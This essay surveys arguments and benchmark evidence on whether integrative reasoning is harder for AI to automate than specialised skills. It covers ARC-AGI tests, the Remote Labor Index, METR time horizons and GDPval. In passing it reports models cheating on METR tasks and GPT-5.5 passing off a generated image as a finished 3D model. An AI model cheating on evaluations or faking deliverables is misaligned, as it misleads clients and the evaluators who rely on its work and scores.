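"Intractable" here means NP-hard, that is, at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast general solution, but nobody has proved this, and the proof of intractability depends on it. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that does not even approximately match human behaviour.

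The main objection is that the proof requires far more of Dr. Ingenia than the story does. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that step 3 uses the learning method on Hirahara's examples, which need not involve people, so the method has to work on any data that a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, mostly make legal moves. A method that worked only on human behaviour would satisfy Dr. Ingenia but wouldn't solve Hirahara's problem, so there would be no contradiction.

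Nothing in the proof's mathematics is specific to human behaviour, so if the proof worked, it would also show that no machine could learn to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Neural networks learned to do this well in 2012. Guerzhoy adds the even simpler task of telling dark images from bright ones by their average brightness, which a machine can certainly learn. Many particular cases of a problem can be easy even if the problem is intractable in general.

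Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound, because real engineers have worse data than the hypothetical Dr. Ingenia. Perfect data make the task easier, but having to succeed on every distribution makes it harder, so the result isn't a lower bound on the real problem.

Someone could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes computations that are impossible to learn from examples. A person with a pen and paper can encrypt a message, and a good cipher looks random to anyone without the key. But people can't carry out just any algorithm in their heads, and if the training data include their written working, the computations may become much easier to learn. A repaired proof would also need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and deal with learners whose priors happen to suit that behaviour. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody has proved that a machine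 can learn to be generally intelligent either.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives a simpler result that shows why the choice of distribution matters. Take a fixed list of tasks and let a critic choose how much each one counts. The lowest average score that the critic can give a system A is

min Π(τⱼ, A)

where Π(τⱼ, A) is its score on task τⱼ and the minimum is over all the tasks. If a system scores 95 percent on nine tasks and 10 percent on the tenth, the critic can put all the weight on the tenth and report 10 percent. By that standard no person is generally intelligent either, since everyone is hopeless at something. A claim about general intelligence has to specify which tasks count and how common they are.

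Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also argues from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures were computationally intractable, either the usual belief about hard problems would be false or something exponentially unlikely would have happened. This argument counts against the view that no feasible process can produce general intelligence. It is weaker against the narrower view that no machine can learn such intelligence from examples of human behaviour, because evolution didn't use such examples.

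Even a valid version of the proof might not show that general intelligence is harder to automate than specialised skill, since it would apply to any sufficiently complex learning task, specialised or not. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that even if engineers could build each mental ability separately, combining them would be intractable, because otherwise the whole job would be tractable. But this assumes that the whole job is intractable, which the proof failed to establish.

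Fodor's own argument is easier to defend because its conclusion is weaker. Guerzhoy classifies it as a claim that human-level language may be intractable, and notes that Fodor didn't think people always solve the frame problem exactly. If people manage with good guesses, a machine may be able to as well. The intractability of judging relevance perfectly would then be no reason to expect integrative reasoning to be automated last.

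### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected almost the opposite of what Fodor's argument suggests. In 1988 he observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement was difficult or impossible. He attributed this to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving but far less time to refine abstract thought. We find walking easy because we are unaware of the difficult work it involves. If this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, holds generally, some specialised physical skills should be harder to automate than reasoning.

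Recent results support him in part. In 2025, when language models were solving Olympiad mathematics problems, V-JEPA 2-AC still often failed to pick up and place a box, even though people did some of the planning. In 2026, H-JEPA's four-legged robot sometimes failed to reach its goal even in a simulated maze, which leaves out much of the difficulty of real movement, such as worn joints and slippery floors.

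But driving requires fast perception and control, and Waymo's cars drive themselves. Perception has also proved much easier to automate than Moravec's remark suggests, since neural networks now recognise objects and transcribe speech very well. The remaining difficulty seems to be mainly handling varied objects in unfamiliar places.

A lack of data may explain the gap between reasoning and movement better than evolution does. The internet contains trillions of words but very few recordings of the forces on a hand as it ties a shoelace, so robots have had much less to learn from. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 on data from many homes and several kinds of robot, together with images and text from the web. It could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though it still made many mistakes. If lack of data is the main problem, the gap should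 shrink as companies collect more, but more data will help less if movement is hard for the evolutionary reasons Moravec gave.

The paradox may also partly reflect which tasks people choose to mention. Recognising a printed digit is easy for both people and machines, and predicting an earthquake is hard for both, so neither makes a striking example. A fair test would compare a representative sample of physical and intellectual tasks.

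Moravec's paradox is a serious problem for the claim that integrative reasoning is harder to automate than every specialised task, if those tasks include physical ones. Automating integrative reasoning before even one narrow skill, such as folding any item of clothing as well as a person does, would refute the claim. The claim is more plausible if it compares integrative reasoning only with specialised intellectual work.

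Many physical jobs require both skilled movement and judgement about what is relevant. A plumber in an unfamiliar house has to loosen a corroded joint, but also has to notice that a stain on the bedroom ceiling may explain the leak in the kitchen. If a robot failed at the whole job, researchers wouldn't know which part was too hard. They could test the two separately by having an AI system view the house through a camera and instruct a person with no plumbing experience. If the repairs went well, the robot's main problem would be movement. If the person carried out every instruction successfully but the system still missed the stain, the problem would be judging what is relevant.

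## What the ARC tests show about learning unfamiliar tasks

The ARC tests are meant to measure how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks, separately from its physical skill and expert knowledge. A plumber does this kind of learning when working out how the pipes run in an unfamiliar house before repairing anything. Chollet published the first test in 2019, with problems intended to be easy for people but impossible to prepare for, so that developers couldn't get a good score just by training on more examples. Language models did badly for years, which made the tests some of the best evidence that scaling had not produced generality. In 2026 the top score on the newest test rose from under 1 percent to 100 percent, and researchers now disagree about how much that proves.

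### A puzzle with a hidden rule

The first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of the coloured-grid puzzles that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model attempted. The solver usually sees three example pairs of grids and has two attempts to draw the missing grid in a new pair. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle has a different rule and assumes only "core knowledge" that children usually have before the age of four, such as the idea of an object.

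Suppose the first grid in each pair has four rows and four columns, with some cells black and the rest red, blue, green or yellow. In the second grid, colours have replaced the black cells so that each row and column contains all four. A solver who notices this can complete the new grid. If a row has red, blue, black and green cells, the black one must become yellow. The next puzzle might require reflecting a shape in a line, so this rule would not help.

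Two people who tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent. AI systems stayed below 20 percent until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) credits the later breakthrough to models that reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3. It adds that even the language models of March 2026 did poorly without such reasoning. This is evidence against the view that more pre-training is enough by itself, but not against a broader scaling view that includes reinforcement learning and more computation while the model is answering.

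ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The winner of that year's competition solved 24 percent of the hidden puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that by July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1.

### A game with no stated rules or goal

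ARC-AGI-3 uses games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

In the game ls20, the player moves around a map and has to deliver a symbol to a goal. *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* explains that the symbol must first match the goal's colour, shape and rotation, and that the player must reach the goal before running out of energy. A new player knows none of this and has to discover which object they control, what changes the symbol, and that the shrinking bar represents energy.

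In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), members of Tufa Labs, a research team that builds agents for these games, described their agents' typical mistakes. The agents often treated emptying the energy bar as the goal. Some prepared the symbol correctly and reached the exit, but didn't make the last move because it seemed to lead outside the maze, whereas a person would try it.

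ARC Prize rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. It also considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. Ten members of the public then tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, and a typical person might well fail several.

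These games test how well a player learns something unfamiliar, but they are a weaker test of integrative reasoning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, but the player never needs to realise that a fact from law or medicine matters, because the games draw only on core knowledge and what happens on the screen.

### Counting moves

If a person needs h actions to finish a level and an AI system needs a, the system's score for the level is

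(h / a)², capped at 1

If h is 10, a system that needs 20 actions scores 25 percent and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. But ARC Prize stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so few models would reach 100. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and fails the fourth scores 6/15, or 40 percent.

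At launch, h was based on the second-best of the ten people. A revision in April 2026 based it instead on a player near the middle of those who finished the level. The revision also raised the cap slightly, so a model that beats people on one level can make up for being slower on another, though the score for a game cannot exceed 100 percent.

Models that play very differently can get the same total score. A model would score 30 percent if it finished every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as a person, or if it played perfectly on levels worth 30 percent of the marks and failed all the others.

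The score counts only moves in the game, so a model can think for any length of time between them. It also doesn't include anything the model learned in training, although Chollet's definition of intelligence takes prior experience into account. A perfect score therefore shows that a model can learn a new game in as few moves as a person, but not that it needed as little prior experience to do so.

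### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*). Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better that spring. ARC Prize studied 160 of their games, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes what went wrong.

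The models often noticed what individual actions did but didn't connect them. In one game, Opus learned by its fourth move that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container to the right angle and then use it to copy the target picture. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5, for example, took ls20 for the arcade game Breakout. A lucky win could also reinforce a false theory. Opus finished the first level of another game believing that clicking teleported its character, then got stuck on the second because it kept relying on that idea.

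Scores rose quickly after that. The table gives the main results. The later ones come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The last column gives results for harnesses that preserve the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | All leading models | Below 1% | – |
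| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize also runs competitions for open-source systems that work offline, and announced this year's results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25 percent. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56 percent, which left the $700,000 grand prize unclaimed. Tufa's entry for the competition's first milestone in June ran on an open model with 27 billion weights, so progress on these games hasn't been limited to the largest models.

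ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI models for about five years, whereas a model came within 0.1 points of a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 after just over five months. This resembles the test of the scaling view proposed earlier, in which developers increase the training and someone else picks hidden, unfamiliar tasks. The scores rose as the scaling view predicts, but the developers didn't commit to a fixed architecture beforehand or reveal how much of the improvement came from computation. The result therefore supports the view but isn't a controlled test of it.

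### Forgetting between moves

The two harnesses differ in what the model remembers. With the standard harness, it can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and uses compaction when the history gets long. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both at several levels of reasoning effort:

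| Effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More effort raised the score by 24 points with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. This is probably because a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work out much of the game again from its notes, and more effort helps it do that well. More effort also lowered the cost, because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

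Astra's weights were the same in both cases, so its lower score with the standard harness came mostly from losing information, not from being unable to work out the rules. The Provider Adapter also allows a fairer comparison with people, since ARC Prize's human players could remember their reasoning between moves. However, the adapter combines preserved reasoning with compaction, and these results don't show how much each contributed.

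Even very good notes seem to be a poor substitute for a full record. Like compaction, they may leave out a failed experiment that becomes important only when the next level introduces a new object. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for the competition's best paper with a system that avoids this problem by keeping everything the model has seen and done in a game and letting the model search that record by writing code.

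The results also show that a model can learn an unfamiliar game without changing its weights. But the games test learning only over a very short period. People's attempts lasted a median of 7.4 minutes, and the score doesn't depend on remembering a game the following week.

### Is the harness part of the architecture?

If architecture includes how information moves through a system, a harness that returns earlier reasoning to the model is part of the whole system's architecture, but it doesn't change the architecture of the network inside. In one version of the necessity claim, general intelligence requires feedback within the network and lasting changes to its weights. The Provider Adapter supplies neither, so if Astra is a transformer with fixed weights, as almost all language models are, learning a new game as efficiently as a person doesn't require those two features of the brain.

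A defender of the necessity claim could reply that the stored reasoning does the job of the hippocampus. That may be fair, but it would mean that ordinary software can do that job, which makes it harder to argue that a general machine needs the brain's design.

In July, OpenAI raised the separate question of whether using a harness is fair, when its own harness lifted GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8 to 38.3 percent. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet distinguishes harnesses that are built for the test, or that contain knowledge of its format, from general settings available to every customer. He accepts general settings as long as testers report them and the cost. This seems right, because a general memory contains no information about how to win a particular game, so the model still has to work that out.

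An earlier experiment shows why the first kind is a problem. Researchers at Duke University built a harness using three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on the others. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it. Neither game was among the three the researchers had used, although The Decoder describes the first as a known game. The harness therefore transferred to one new game, but good results on some games did not guarantee that it would work on the next.

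### Writing down the rules

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra built compact symbolic world models of unfamiliar games, writing each game's rules as logical statements and inventing a shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. In the game ls20, a player might write that a certain square turns the symbol by 90 degrees and that the symbol needs three more turns. They could then plan a route on paper without using any moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels.

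Other systems have used similar strategies. In July, Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out its own equations for reflections. Tufa's system writes and runs Python programs as it plays, and the team found that its hand-designed tools made the model perform worse (ARC Prize).

This is evidence against the view that language models can't build world models that predict the results of their actions. But the games are far simpler than a real kitchen, because each has a small grid and nothing changes until the player acts.

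The strategy also partly supports Marcus's case for explicit symbols, although he wanted engineers to build them in, whereas Astra developed its own notation for each game. Systems that use only symbols remain far behind. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it scored 31.53 percent on the competition's leaderboard, more than either managed alone.

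### Preparing for a test that nobody can prepare for

A hidden set of puzzles prevents models from memorising the answers, but developers can still train on puzzles of the same kind. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that Google's Gemini 3 had at least seen a lot of ARC material. When researchers gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's colour code.

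ARC Prize tried to prevent this in the third test by making the 110 private games different from the 25 public ones. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format was public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. Guanghan Ning checked for this with Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5's lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 also scored about the same as Claude Fable 5 on Witness, despite leading Anthropic's Fable models by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

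Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result on an unusual game might be an isolated case, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 improved across Witness as a whole, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3. This fits the reinforcement learning experiments, in which training helped most with tasks like those the model had practised. These results are for a model from July, and we can't assume Astra has the same pattern.

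Practice with similar games could explain part of the rise in scores, but it can't teach a system the particular rules of a hidden game. People who have played many video games have an advantage too. More seriously, a good ARC score doesn't prove that a system is general. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with only 76,000 weights that learns each puzzle from scratch, with no other training. It solved 20 percent of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, yet it can't hold a conversation or write a program. Astra's score is more impressive partly because the model can also do research calculations and write software.

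### Chollet's position and the next test

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that AI could reliably automate a field only if the model already knew a lot about it and could check its results. They thought human reasoning didn't depend on knowledge in the same way. They wrote that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce revolutionary new ideas were still "firmly within the realm of science fiction".

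The scores since then make part of this argument harder to defend, because the test was designed so that knowledge of particular subjects would help little. Chollet could still reply that games give clear feedback when a player finishes a level, and that developers may have trained the models extensively on similar games.

At the launch in March, he said that a true AGI would eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, because ordinary people can. This makes solving the games a requirement for AGI, but not proof of it. ARC Prize describes its tests as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, and expects to replace them as that gap changes. Finding tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI is useful, even though critics can fairly complain that such a series of tests could never show that AGI has arrived. If researchers could no longer find any such tasks, that would be strong evidence of general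 intelligence.

Faisal reports that by December the foundation had moved on to what it calls the "invention gap". It distinguishes working through a precisely stated problem, which it thinks leading models now do very well, from coming up with a new idea. It puts the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge found with Claude, in the first category. That is debatable, because a problem can be precisely stated for more than a century and still need new ideas. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to release in the first quarter of 2027, will have to separate the two well enough to score them.

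## Whole projects compared with separate tasks

The ARC games leave out most of what makes paid work complicated, such as vague instructions, professional software and clients' preferences. If integrative reasoning is harder to automate than specialised skill, AI systems should do worse on whole projects than their results on separate tasks would suggest, and they do, often by a wide margin. But a project can also fail because small errors accumulate, because one weak skill spoils the product, or because success is hard to check and therefore hard to train for. The gap would support the claim about integrative reasoning only if some of it remained after accounting for these other causes.

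### Errors, weak skills and missing feedback

Suppose a system gets each step of a job right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and one mistake ruins the result. It then completes n steps with probability p^n. At 99 percent reliability, it completes a 100-step job only 37 percent of the time. In practice, workers notice and repair many of their mistakes. If the system fixes a proportion c of its errors, its chance of success is

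(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))^n

When c is 90 percent, this comes to 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. A system that fails most long jobs can therefore start completing most of them by checking its work, without getting better at the individual steps.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production based on weak links, named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a project needs five skills, and a system succeeds 95 percent of the time at four of them but only 20 percent at the fifth. Its chance of completing the project is 0.95^4 × 0.2, or 16 percent. Perfecting the four strong skills would raise that only to 20 percent, whereas raising the weak one to 95 percent would bring it to 77 percent.

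Checking also matters in training, because reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work that no program can score, such as a kitchen design. A system that can't distinguish good work from bad can't correct its own mistakes, so its errors accumulate faster.

These problems can all arise within a single specialism. Someone translating a long novel can make hundreds of small errors, handle dialect badly and have no way to test whether the jokes work.

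### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects, most of which they bought from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. The fields include architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and video games. Each project comes with a brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

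An AI agent gets the brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

Judges agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time, but two judges who each rejected 97 percent of the work at random would agree 94 percent of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). When almost all the work fails, a high rate of agreement doesn't show that judges would agree about borderline work.

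| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

In July 2026, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* put Fable 5's completion rate at 16.1 percent. That figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the researchers could evaluate the rest. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6 percent even if it had failed all the others. The top score is now 15.8 percent on *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard of Scale AI, a data company that helps to run the index. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they probably understate what the best agents can do now.

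Better models don't account for all of the sixfold rise, which is a comparison between whole systems, including their harnesses. The first agents could spend up to $30 on a project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the three newest models had $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5), up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise the work.

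The automation rate also gives cheap and expensive projects equal weight. Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but those projects were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2 percent.

### Why the projects failed

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' comments on the 2025 agents into four kinds of failure. The quality was poor in 45.6 percent of submissions, the work was incomplete in 35.7 percent, files were corrupt or unusable in 17.6 percent, and parts of the work were inconsistent in 14.8 percent. Some submissions had more than one of these faults. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes.

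Most of these faults don't look like failures of integration. Childlike drawings suggest weak drawing skill, and an agent that delivers an empty file probably hasn't opened it. Inconsistency is the fault most likely to be a failure of integration, since it means the agent didn't fit the parts together. In one example, a house looked different from one view to the next. But even this could simply be because an image generator drew each view separately, with no shared model of the house. An agent that renders every view from one 3D model avoids the problem without reasoning any better.

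Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check and correct their work, especially when checking means looking at a building or playing a game. The Center for AI Safety found that its critic agent improved the results, which supports this explanation, but the Center doesn't report by how much.

The researchers also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. They set its threshold so that it accepted 3.3 percent of the work from four earlier systems overall, as the human judges had, then used it on two new systems. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25 percent for the human judges, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33 percent. It still ranked the models almost correctly, so it could be useful for tracking relative progress.

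An AI judge can miss faked work. In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the difference, and using such software is one of the things current agents do worst. Developers who used this judge to score attempts in training would reward convincing fakes as well as good work.

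### Longer projects were not harder

The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased. If accumulated errors were the main obstacle, agents should have failed more often on the longer projects. Current models still cannot do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art work that would take a person hours.

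This fits the weak-skill explanation much better. It isn't conclusive, because a 15.8 percent success rate on 240 projects means only about 38 successes, and GPT-5.5 had 15. The hours a project takes a human may also be a poor measure of how many steps an agent has to take.

Length matters more in software. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times people on a set of tasks, records which ones a model completes, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

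chance of success = logistic(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "50 percent time horizon". When t = h, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50 percent chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, not how long the model can work.

METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, and the update showed that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

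The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent each time. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* called any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on its earlier set of tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of those 228 tasks took people that long.

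Equal proportional increases in time horizon aren't equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

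Even automatic scoring can fail. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

METR's results probably differ from the Remote Labor Index's mainly because METR's tasks are more alike. A longer software task often needs more of the same skills, so each extra hour is another chance to go wrong, whereas a longer freelance project may just need a skill that models happen to have. METR's original tasks were also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges, including that none of the tasks involve other agents and that mistakes have consequences in very few of them.

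### Real research tasks at AI companies

Records of work inside AI companies fall somewhere between the two. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Longer tasks failed more often, but not as often as they would if errors simply accumulated. If every hour carried the same independent risk of ruining the task, doubling the length would square the success rate. October's 46 percent would fall to 21 percent, and March's 23 percent to 5 percent. The agents may have caught many of their errors, or the tasks may have varied a lot in difficulty, including many that agents could do at almost any length.

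The kind of work affected agents' success more than the length of the task did. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Writing that code is a specialised engineering job, so the low success rate doesn't fit a simple ranking in which agents do worst at integrative work.

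Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such records to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do at work. He estimates that agents reach 80 percent reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the projections would still be three or four times as long as his estimates.

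### GDPval and detailed instructions

AI looks far more capable on a third measurement, GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance, and take an expert about seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, another expert then ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a person and one by a model. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reported the first results, in which Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 percent of comparisons and GPT-5 won or tied 38.8 percent.

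GPT-5 scored 1.7 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Both this test and GDPval compare a model's work with a professional's on jobs that take hours, so length can't explain most of the large difference in scores. The type of product probably explains much of it. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which suit a language model better than the animation and 3D design in the Remote Labor Index.

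The instructions also differ. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points out that GDPval describes each task in detail and requires little background knowledge, whereas the freelance briefs leave more unstated. Someone who writes detailed instructions has already decided much of what is relevant, which is the part of the work Fodor thought would be hardest for machines. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that each brief and its files contained enough information to do the job, but an agent still had to work out how to use it.

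Newer GDPval rankings are harder to compare with human work. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis put Claude Opus 4.8 first with 1,890 points. These ratings come from comparing models with one another, so they don't measure how often any model matches an expert. In November, Hong (2026) ran a more direct test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, giving six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

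### Polanyi's paradox

Vague instructions are a problem partly because experts can't always put what they know into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. In 2014 the economist David Autor called this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which work computers had taken over. A programmer can write down the rules of bookkeeping, but nobody can write complete rules for cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl or composing a persuasive paragraph, even though many people do both easily. Computers had therefore replaced a lot of clerical work while leaving many cleaners and managers in their jobs.

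A system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the rules. Autor recognised this in 2014 but doubted how far it would go, partly because a system trained on pictures of chairs might not learn that a chair is for sitting on. Language models now write persuasive paragraphs, so the difficulty of stating the rules has turned out to be a much weaker obstacle than it looked then, at least for text.

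Examples have limits too. A finished floor plan doesn't show which layouts the architect rejected, or why. Developers can do without those reasons if they can reliably score new attempts, but Polanyi's paradox applies to scoring as well. Mazeika and colleagues gave judges a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They had to rely on people's overall judgement instead, which is slow and expensive to use in training.

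None of this is specific to integrative reasoning. Cracking an egg is a narrow skill, and it is as hard to put into words as managing a company.

### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They think this matters for forecasts in which AI takes over AI research, because most tests of AI's ability to do that research use tasks that are easy to verify. In their own test, frontier agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them unambiguously. Leading machine learning conferences reject most submissions, so how much weight this result deserves depends on how the reviewers would have treated comparable papers by people.

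METR's November update gives similar evidence. Models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument takes few steps and no design software, so accumulated errors and clumsy use of tools can't easily explain this second result. The remaining explanations are poor training for work that is hard to check, some missing skill in philosophy, or difficulty weighing many considerations at once.

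AI can be improving at open-ended tasks even as the gap between its scores on those and on checkable tasks grows. Suppose scores on checkable tasks rise from 20 to 90 percent while scores on open-ended tasks rise from 2 to 16 percent. The gap widens from 18 points to 74, although the open-ended score has grown eightfold and the checkable score less than fivefold. If both continued to rise, the gap would eventually have to shrink, because the checkable score can't pass 100. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which depends on human judgement, rose sixfold in less than a year.

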